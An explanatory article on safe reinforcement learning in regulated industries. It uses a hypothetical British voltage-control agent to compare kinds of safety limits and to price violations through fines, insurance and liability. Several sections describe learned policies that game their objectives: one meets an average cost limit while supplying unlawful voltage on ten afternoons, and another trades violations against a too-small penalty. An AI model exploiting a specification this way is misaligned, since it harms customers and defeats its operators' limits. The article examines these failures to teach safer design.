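# The costs and dangers of training and deploying reinforcement learning agents without safety guarantees in regulated industries

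## Learning by trial and error, and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions without being shown the right answers. It tries actions and receives a number that scores the results. Over thousands or millions of attempts, training makes actions that score well more frequent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, health care and the fine-tuning of large language models among its uses.

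A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, including bad ones. A bad move in a board game can only lose the game, but a bad action in medicine, aviation, banking or electricity supply can hurt someone or break the law. Regulators in these industries require evidence of safety before a system may act. Many papers on "safe reinforcement learning" describe methods that can help, but the guarantees they provide differ a great deal, and some allow conduct that a regulator would not.

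### The parts of the problem

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes the state, a description of the present situation, and chooses an action. The situation then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from beginning to end, such as a game, a hospital stay or a day. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the average total reward per episode.

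The total reward matters because an action's effects can arrive late. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow, where each decision about the feed changes both the immediate yield and all later growth. An agent that starts without knowing such effects has to explore, which means trying actions to learn their results. Exploration takes computing time in a simulator, but the burden is greater on a live system (the real plant, vehicle or patient). *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that each real attempt by a robot uses time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

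At some point the developer may stop the learning and release a frozen policy. Its actions still depend on what it observes, but the rule for choosing them no longer changes.

Developers now also train language-model agents in this way. These are language models that use software tools, for instance to query a database or run code. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same scheme to them, with the model as the policy, each tool call as an action, and the user's request plus the record of earlier calls and their results as the state. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes three routes to tool use, namely prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven training.

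### A voltage agent and its legal limit

A hypothetical British company runs a local electricity network and wants an agent to set its voltage controls. Rooftop solar panels raise the voltage around midday, and cooking and heating lower it in the evening. The company can switch in capacitor banks to raise the voltage and use batteries to absorb or release power. The agent chooses new settings every five minutes, which makes 288 decisions in each one-day episode and 105,120 a year. Its state consists of the latest voltage readings, the present settings, the charge in the batteries, the hour and the weather forecast. The reward is lower when the wires lose more energy as heat or when the switches and batteries wear more.

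The design is realistic. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes an agent with much the same states, actions and rewards, though it was trained only in simulation, on a small standard test network with 24 decisions per episode.

In Britain, the *Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002*, in their original version, set the standard low-voltage supply at 230 volts and allow it to vary from 6 per cent below that to 10 per cent above, or between 216.2 and 253 volts. The distributor must keep the supply within this band "save in exceptional circumstances", which regulation 27 does not define. The regulation does not provide for averaging, so 235 volts at night does not make up for 256 volts in the same street on a sunny afternoon.

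Electricity supply is a regulated domain, meaning an activity in which law or a supervisor sets safety limits, demands evidence and can punish or stop the operator. A British minister can order a network company to switch off equipment that breaches the rules and endangers people or the supply, and the breach is itself an offence. These rules apply whatever technology the company uses. An agent with the same algorithm could run the heating in an office block, where a mistake would mostly leave staff cold. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024), researchers have used real environments in only a few cases, mainly in low-risk settings of that kind.

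### The constrained problem

Most work on safe reinforcement learning adds a second number to the reward. At each step the training algorithm also records a cost signal, which is not money. For the voltage agent, let it be 1 for every five-minute interval in which any customer's voltage leaves the legal band, and 0 otherwise. An interval with a 1 is a violation. The problem then reads:

maximise over π:  E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

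subject to:  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps in an episode (288 in the example), and r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost signal at step t. E is the expected value, meaning the average over all the episodes that the same policy could produce as weather, demand and its own random choices vary. Somebody has to pick the limit d. Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many papers also multiply later terms by a discount factor slightly below one, which makes the mathematics easier but counts an evening violation for less than a morning one, even though the two are equal under the law.

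Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways to write the safety limit, and this one is among the most popular. It is technically convenient because the total of the cost signals has the same form as the total of the rewards, so methods for handling one carry over to the other.

### How an agent can meet an average limit and break the law

Suppose the company sets d = 1, an average of one violation a day. That is 0.35 per cent of the day's intervals, which seems strict. Suppose also that the trained policy keeps every voltage inside the band on 355 days of the year. On the ten brightest days of spring, it fills the batteries by noon, so the midday solar power has nowhere to go and the far end of one street sits at 256 volts from noon until three o'clock. Each of those afternoons contains 36 violations, which makes 360 over the year. The average is 0.99 a day, so the policy meets the company's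 limit.

The policy meets its limit and nothing has gone wrong in training, but the company has supplied unlawful voltage for three hours on each of ten afternoons.

One remedy is to measure the bad days separately. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compute the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, called conditional value at risk. For the voltage policy, the worst tenth of the year is 36.5 days. All 360 violations fall on those days, an average of 9.9 a day, which is almost ten times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times that budget.

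Most of those policies also missed the average limit, a separate weakness that arises because the algorithms steer towards the limit but nothing forces them to reach it. The one algorithm that met it, with a mean of 19, still had a worst tenth of 139 and collected about a ninth of the better performers' reward. However, on two simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept a high reward.

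A yearly average also leaves out what the company could know by noon. The expected number of violations is about one before the day begins, but 36 at noon if the batteries are full and the sky is clear. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, would apply the limit at every point. After any sequence of events that the policy can lead to, the expected future cost must stay below a bound for the current state. The voltage policy would fail this check on all ten days. Gan and Mandal prove that, under this stricter rule, finding even a nearly optimal policy becomes NP-hard (roughly, no known method solves all large cases efficiently) if the policy can depend only on the current state. They also give an efficient method for policies that take past events into account.

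### High-probability and every-step limits

A limit can instead apply to the probability of any violation. For example, the company might require at least a 99 per cent chance that a day passes without one. That would still allow three or four days with violations in a typical year, and it would not limit how bad those days are. An every-step limit allows no violations, so c_t must be 0 at each of the 105,120 decisions with probability one.

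| Limit | Condition on the voltage agent | What a year may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | At most 1 violation a day on average | About 365 violations, in any pattern |
| Worst tenth | At most 1 violation a day on average over the worst tenth of days | One whole afternoon of 36 violations, if the other days are clean |
| High probability | A 99 per cent chance of a day without violations | Three or four bad days, of any severity |
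| Every step | No violation at any step | No violations |

The chance of at least one violation in a day cannot exceed the expected number of violations that day, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to link the different formulations. An average limit of d = 0.01 a day therefore implies the 99 per cent condition, and d = 0 implies the every-step limit. These implications are less useful in practice because developers have to estimate the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measuring it exactly would take infinitely many runs. A sample of days without violations therefore cannot establish that the average is exactly zero.

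The voltage regulation resembles an every-step limit with an exception for unusual events. Su and colleagues find that most limits in power systems must hold at every instant, but some lines and voltages may exceed theirs briefly, and a limit on the total over time describes those cases fairly. Bloor and colleagues, writing for chemical engineers, call limits in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

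The phrase "with high probability" often describes the learning procedure, not the voltage on a given day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during learning meets the limit, but that limit still applies to the average. A company could therefore have the ten unlawful afternoons even if the guarantee held.

### During training, after it, or both

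Su and colleagues quote a definition from 2015 under which safe reinforcement learning respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A guarantee can therefore cover the learning period, the period after training, or both. A guarantee that covers only the frozen policy after training may be enough for a company whose agent has learned in a simulator. But if the agent learns on the live network, the company is supplying paying customers during the learning period. An agent that experiments with one decision in twenty makes 5,256 trial settings in a year, and a company's own experiments probably do not count as the exceptional circumstances in the regulations. Akter and Nazaripouya likewise hold that a safe final policy is not enough.

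Their experiment also shows why safe training does not establish a safe policy. While the agent trained, a separate module, designed to imitate a human operator, previewed each action in a power-flow simulation. Whenever the preview showed a voltage outside the limits, the module searched for a better setting and applied it. Violations during training fell to nearly zero, but the two researchers acknowledge that this result reflects the corrected actions, not the agent's own choices. So they switched the module off, tested the policy alone for 50 simulated episodes, and observed no violations. This is encouraging, but the test covered 1,200 decisions, which the hypothetical voltage agent would make in just over four days, and it did not prove that the policy is safe, as a safety guarantee would.

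*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety during training or deployment. The paper proves that if training with its own method starts from a safe policy, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the safety limit by more than a certain margin. The limit can apply to an average or to the probability of leaving the safe region during an episode. Running more trial episodes before each update shrinks the margin, down to a floor that depends on systematic errors in the estimates. The guaranteed probability falls as the number of updates grows.

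The proof depends on assumptions, including that the limit responds smoothly to changes in the policy and that an acceptable update exists at each step. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone do not meet all of them. Under every safety guarantee, violations stay within a limit if certain assumptions hold, and somebody has to check whether they hold for the plant in question.

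The most demanding guarantee requires the agent to stay within a safety limit at every step, even while it is learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links this guarantee to extremely safety-critical uses such as health care and planetary exploration. Some methods that aim for it add a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they reach the system it controls.

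### Why a penalty in the reward is not a guarantee

The simplest way to discourage voltage violations is to subtract a fixed number from the reward whenever one occurs. Suppose the penalty is 10 points per interval, and leaving the batteries idle during an interval causes a violation but saves 12 points of wear. Training will then favour the violation, because the penalty lets the agent trade voltage against wear and doesn't set a limit on voltage.

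Su and colleagues write that an agent tends to ignore the constraint when the penalty is below some level, and that raising the penalty far above that level tends to make the agent so cautious that it stops exploring. *CSPO* (2026) adds that with smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, the weight must typically be infinitely large for the penalized problem to match the constrained one exactly.

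There may be no right value for a fixed weight on the constrained quantity itself. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows this with an example that can be checked by hand. The problem is to find the angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that makes cos x as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Suppose the limit is replaced by a fixed weight w, and the problem becomes minimising cos x + w·sin x. Over this range the curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end and no weight gives 30 degrees. For any w below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any w above 1 it is at 0 degrees, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x.

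Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability, which matters to a supervisor. Raising d from 1 to 2 visibly changes a stated requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. Anyone can also compare the stated level with the measured one. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for mere preferences, and they concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

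A common improvement, the Lagrangian method, replaces the fixed weight with one that rises while the measured cost is above d and falls while it is below. This method aims at the limit directly, but Su and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee strict compliance and may oscillate around the boundary. The simulated voltage tests by Akter and Nazaripouya are consistent with that warning. An agent that learned about voltage only through its reward left 0.49 per cent of voltage readings outside the permitted range of 5 per cent either side of nominal. The Lagrangian version left 0.41 per cent outside the range, and its largest deviation was slightly worse, at 6.1 per cent compared with 5.8 per cent.

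## What one violation costs

A cost signal counts violations but doesn't measure their severity. In the voltage example, the training algorithm records a 1 both for five minutes at 254 volts that nobody notices and for five minutes at 270 volts that ruins the boilers in a whole street. Anyone deciding whether to run the agent therefore also needs to know the cost of a violation in money, harm and lost permission. Multiplying that cost by the expected number of violations, which the next section estimates, gives the total expected cost.

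### The parts of the price

The most obvious result of a violation is direct harm, such as an injury, a burnt-out appliance or a trading loss. Governments put a monetary value on preventing a death when they weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits. For 2024, the US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million per death prevented. It bases this figure on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. A court may award a family much more or much less.

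After a violation, the operator has to pay engineers, lawyers and often outside consultants to find out what happened. The system may stand idle during the investigation while the operator keeps paying wages and leases. If every copy of the software has the same fault, an accident at one site forces the operator to recall or update all of them. A regulator may also fine the operator or suspend its licence, cutting off all the revenue that depends on it. Injured people may file claims years later, and insurance may not cover them.

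Most violations lead to only a few of these consequences, so the price is an average:

P = D + p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

D is the cost that every violation brings. Each p is the probability that a violation leads to some further consequence, such as an investigation, and the matching L is the cost of that consequence.

A price per violation must also define what counts as one violation, because a regulator may count differently from a training algorithm. The ten unlawful afternoons in the voltage example contain 360 violations of five minutes each. A regulator that fines by the day would count ten, and one that counts each affected home on each day would count 400 for a street of 40 affected homes.

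### Maximum penalties

The fine is the easiest part to look up. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the amounts for electricity in *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* and those for health in *Penalty adjustment and table*. The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) covers aircraft and road vehicles. Agencies normally raise these amounts for inflation every year, but a government shutdown left them without the price data for October 2025. In a White House budget office memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) therefore told them to keep using the 2025 amounts.

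The European figure comes from the AI Act, in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024. A July 2026 amendment, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, left the ceiling unchanged.

| Domain | Maximum penalty | Year of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity reliability, US | $1,584,648 per violation per day | 2025 | eCFR |
| Medical devices, US | $35,466 per violation; $2,364,503 for all violations in one proceeding | 2025 | eCFR |
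| Health data, US, if the organisation could not reasonably have known | $73,011 per violation; $2,190,294 per calendar year | 2025 | eCFR |
| Aviation, US | $75,000 per violation by a larger company; $1,212,278 for knowingly withholding safety-critical information about an aircraft design | 2025 | Department of Transportation |
| Road vehicles, US | $27,874 per violation; $139,356,994 for a related series | 2025 | Department of Transportation |
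| High-risk AI systems, EU | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 2024, unchanged in 2026 | Council of the European Union |

The American electricity penalty applies to violations of reliability standards that cover the high-voltage bulk system but not local distribution. The hypothetical British company answers to the energy regulator, Ofgem, which can fine a licence holder up to 10 per cent of its turnover.

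Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties depends on the company's size. For large companies it is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion faces up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies just above that size. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million. The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, so companies cannot be fined under the Act for breaching them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

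Several of the American penalties are capped, which also makes a constant price per violation inaccurate. At the maximum rate, the device penalty reaches its cap after 67 violations and the health-data penalty after 30. An agent acting every five minutes could commit 67 violations in less than six hours. Further violations in the same proceeding could still injure people but would not raise the fine.

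### Why a maximum is not an expected fine

The maximum in the table is the largest penalty the law permits. For health data, the penalty for an organisation that could not reasonably have known of its violation starts at $145, about one five-hundredth of the $73,011 maximum. An estimate of fines that uses the maximum for every such violation will probably be far too high.

When an authority sets a fine under the AI Act, it must consider factors including the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider whether the company cooperated, tried to reduce the harm, and reported the breach itself, as well as any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same act. An estimate of the expected fine therefore has to start from past decisions in the same field,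 but there are none yet for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### Knight Capital, Uber and Cruise

Three well-documented failures, at Knight Capital, Uber and Cruise, show how the costs of an automated error add up in a regulated industry. Knight Capital's losses came from faulty trading software, and Uber and Cruise were running driving systems on public roads. None of the three is a case of reinforcement learning going wrong in training.

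On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a financial firm in New Jersey, was running discontinued code in one of its order routers, the software that sends orders to the exchanges. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small ones. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and acquired unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. The losses exceeded $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

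The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed the penalty and made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC found that Knight, in its own assessment, had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, instead of considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) noted that Knight had become part of KCG Holdings by the time it was fined in October 2013.

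The fine equalled about 2.6 per cent of the trading loss. The loss averaged roughly $115 per erroneous order, or $10 million per minute. The damage came from the number of orders the router could send before anyone stopped it, so an engineer who looked only at the loss per order might have underestimated the risk.

The direct harm in the Uber case was the death of Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck her as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A back-up driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but was looking elsewhere. The board voted 3–0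 that the driver's failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and it also criticized an "ineffective safety culture" at Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum, so outsiders can't calculate the full cost, but the halt in testing gives some idea of its scale. METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018) reported that Uber had ended its tests in Arizona. The company didn't resume self-driving tests on public roads until December 2018, in Pittsburgh. Its 2019 share prospectus put its 2018 research spending on self-driving and other technology programmes at $457 million, or about $340 million over nine months. Much of that work continued and kept its value, so the nine-month figure is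 an upper bound on the wasted research spending, not an estimate of the loss. In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer the self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invest $400 million in Aurora.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars in November and dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December.

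In 2024, Cruise paid three fines for incomplete or false reporting of the crash: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal vehicle-safety regulator and $500,000 in a federal criminal case. The fines totaled about $2.1 million. *Fortune* reported a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million with the injured woman.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the whole $10 billion can't be attributed to one crash. Still, the suspension had kept the company's driverless service out of its main market for more than a year, a far greater loss than the fines.

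These are notorious cases, which is why the records are so detailed. They show how large the rare losses can be, but not how often an ordinary violation leads to one.

### Insurance

In the United States, insurance became less certain to cover much of this in January 2026, when optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard wording for general liability policies. These policies ordinarily cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The exclusions were written by Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use. An insurer that adds the broadest one will not pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI.

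The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for several kinds of management and professional liability policy, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

Whether a company loses cover depends on how the exclusion defines AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply to the voltage agent, which chooses switch positions and battery settings and doesn't write text or make images. It probably would apply if the company gave the same job to a language-model agent, and a broad exclusion would apply to either. Some insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

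Even an insurance policy without exclusions does not cover every loss. Many legal systems restrict insurance against regulatory fines. Liability insurance pays claims by other people, so it would not ordinarily have covered Knight's own trading losses or the revenue Cruise lost when it lost its permits.

### Product liability in the European Union

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. To hold a manufacturer liable, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation.

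It requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether a product is defective. It also keeps the manufacturer liable for defects that arise later from software updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer is responsible for the policy it releases and, if the agent keeps learning, may also be responsible for behaviour that did not exist at the time of sale.

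The directive makes some claims easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Poor records add to a company's risk, because a court can order it to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses.

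Electricity is a product under this law, as it was under the old directive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a French case about overvoltage damage, that a network operator counts as a producer if it changes the voltage before delivery to the final customer. An EU network company with a voltage agent could therefore be liable for a household's ruined appliances, although the directive does not cover property used only for business. The hypothetical company is British and outside the directive, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also treats electricity as a product.

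### An assumed price for the voltage example

Nobody has published a cost for five minutes of unlawful voltage on a British street, so we assume $10,000 for the voltage example. The figure is in dollars so that it can be compared with the American penalties, and the invented amounts below are one way to reach it.

| Consequence | Probability per violation | Cost | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
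| Complaints, site visits and damaged appliances | Certain | $500 | $500 |
| Formal investigation, including a fine and repairs | 1 in 500 | $750,000 | $1,500 |
| Fire or serious injury, followed by an order to switch off the agent across the network | 1 in 10,000 | $80 million | $8,000 |
| Total | | | $10,000 |

At $10,000 per violation, one afternoon with 36 violations costs $360,000, and ten such afternoons a year cost $3.6 million. This calculation treats all violations alike, but a regulator would probably respond more severely to the tenth afternoon than to the first.

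Four-fifths of the expected cost of a violation comes from a serious accident that will probably never happen to the company. If each violation carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of that accident, about 96 per cent of years with 360 violations will pass without one. The average cost calculated from those years' accounts would be about $2,000 per violation.

The company cannot easily correct the estimate from experience. If the true probability were 1 in 2,000, the price would be $42,000, yet five years in six would still pass without a serious accident. If it were 1 in 100,000, the price would be $2,800. The company would need about 6,000 violations without a serious accident to say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability was below 1 in 2,000. At 360 a year, that would take nearly 17 years. The company would do better to check whether its decision changes anywhere between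 $2,800 and $42,000.

Insurance can reduce the company's share of the cost, but not the harm to customers. If a policy would pay $60 million of the $80 million, the company's expected cost per violation falls from $10,000 to $4,000, before the premium. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the expected cost stays at $10,000.

An average also doesn't show whether a single loss could ruin the company. A company with $50 million in reserves could not absorb an $80 million loss, however rare. Knight had risk controls and a profitable business, but 45 minutes of trading nearly bankrupted it. A company facing losses of this size needs a separate limit on the largest loss it will accept and a way to stop the system before it reaches that limit.

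### The price of the existing controller

Refusing to deploy the agent also carries risks, because the current controller or human operator makes mistakes too. An estimated 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. The Cruise crash began when a human driver hit the pedestrian and fled. Counting only the new system's violations would favour the old system, however badly it performed.

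Suppose the British company's present rule-based controller causes 100 violations a year. The agent causes 360 but saves $1 million in energy losses and equipment wear. The company breaks even if each of the 260 extra violations costs about $3,850. It loses $1.6 million a year if each costs $10,000 and $9.9 million if each costs $42,000, but gains $272,000 if each costs $2,800. The decision depends on the probability of a serious accident, which the company knows least about.

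If the present controller causes 500 violations a year, the result reverses. The agent prevents 140 violations a year, worth $1.4 million at the assumed price, in addition to the $1 million saving. The company therefore has to measure both controllers the same way. If it logs the agent's voltage every five minutes but learns of the present controller's violations only when customers complain, the present controller will look safer than it is.

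## How many violations to expect during training

The number of violations depends first on what the agent knows when it starts. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell whether an action it has never tried is harmful or good. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes them. Either trying an untried action or avoiding it could therefore be a permanent mistake. No algorithm can guarantee a high reward, because any rule that picks the right action would pick the wrong one if the two outcomes were swapped.

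Most learning theorists avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. For example, they may return the agent to a starting state after each episode, or assume that it can always get from any state to any other. Much of the voltage example fits this assumption because an unlawful 256 volts ends when the sun goes down, but the agent cannot undo a house fire.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

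Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. It concerns agents with a very broad guarantee: in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent eventually acts as well as possible. In symbols, with probability one,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here h_t is everything that has happened before step t. V^π is the average future reward the policy π will earn from that point, with distant rewards counting for less, and V* is the most any policy could earn from there. Cohen and colleagues scale both so that 1 means earning the maximum reward at every step from then on.

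The guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy still available to it. An agent that has wrecked its plant and can never receive reward again therefore satisfies the guarantee, because no other policy could now do better.

The theorem is that, for such an agent, any event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it permanently loses any real chance of causing its destruction. An autopilot incapacitated in this sense could not crash the aircraft whatever it did, so it would have very little control over the aircraft.

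The proof starts by supposing that the agent has tried some course of action ten times in a situation that keeps recurring, and never tries it again. Another possible environment would have looked identical so far, but the eleventh attempt there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell which of the two it is in, and its guarantee covers both, so it has to make the eleventh attempt. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent keeps trying everything forever.

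Suppose a course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a sequence of actions that brings the reward close to its maximum and keeps it there forever. An agent that found one could reasonably stop exploring. The assumption seems safe for an electricity network. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusion holds even without this assumption for every agent shown so far to have the guarantee.

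An agent that can recover from every mistake is in no danger of destruction. The theorem also does not cover an agent that gives up exploring when the likely gain is too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 per cent. Another attempt would then lower the expected value to less than 0.46, so an agent that weighs expected gains against losses stops trying it. Such an agent no longer has to try everything, though it may never find a better action.

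The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The voltage company knows the physics of its network, so it can rule out many environments. It can also freeze the policy after a year. The ordinary algorithms it might use are not guaranteed to become optimal in every environment, so the theorem does not imply that they will end in destruction. But it does show that the company should not require such a guarantee on a live system.

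### Asking for help

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a pilot or a surgeon. Mentee keeps a list of possible environments and possible mentor policies, with a probability for each. At every step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. Since it begins with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing over control falls to zero. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

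The test of Mentee used a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than both its mentor and three other agents, which explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed 6.7 per cent of its decisions to the mentor. At that rate, the voltage agent would call an engineer about 19 times a day.

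The proof requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both on Mentee's list, and the company has to trust the mentor not to explore recklessly. Even then, only the exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief about which action is best.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, the agent's whole objective. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all its decisions. Small risks that would barely lower an average compound in a product. If each of the voltage agent's decisions had a 99.999 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through a year of 105,120 decisions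 without one would be only 35 per cent.

Their first result is that an algorithm that asks for help on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. Asking for help is therefore not enough without some further condition on the problem.

They prove a positive result under two main conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. And what the agent learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones:

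|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation, and L is a constant. If x and x′ are close, using the mentor's action from x′ in x is almost as safe as taking the right action for x. Under these conditions, as the planned period of operation gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor for help.

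The condition could fail in the voltage example. A setting that is safe when the battery is 98 per cent full and can still absorb some solar power may be unsafe when the battery is full and can absorb none. The engineers would need to describe the situation to the agent so that these two cases are far apart.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where some mistakes are permanent and the agent is never reset. In its algorithm, the agent picks a provisional action and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

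The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out the constants, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions with one measurement and about 534,000 with ten. With ten measurements, an engineer would therefore have to make more than half of the decisions, and a real network has far more than ten measurements. The bound on how far the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's grows at a similar rate.

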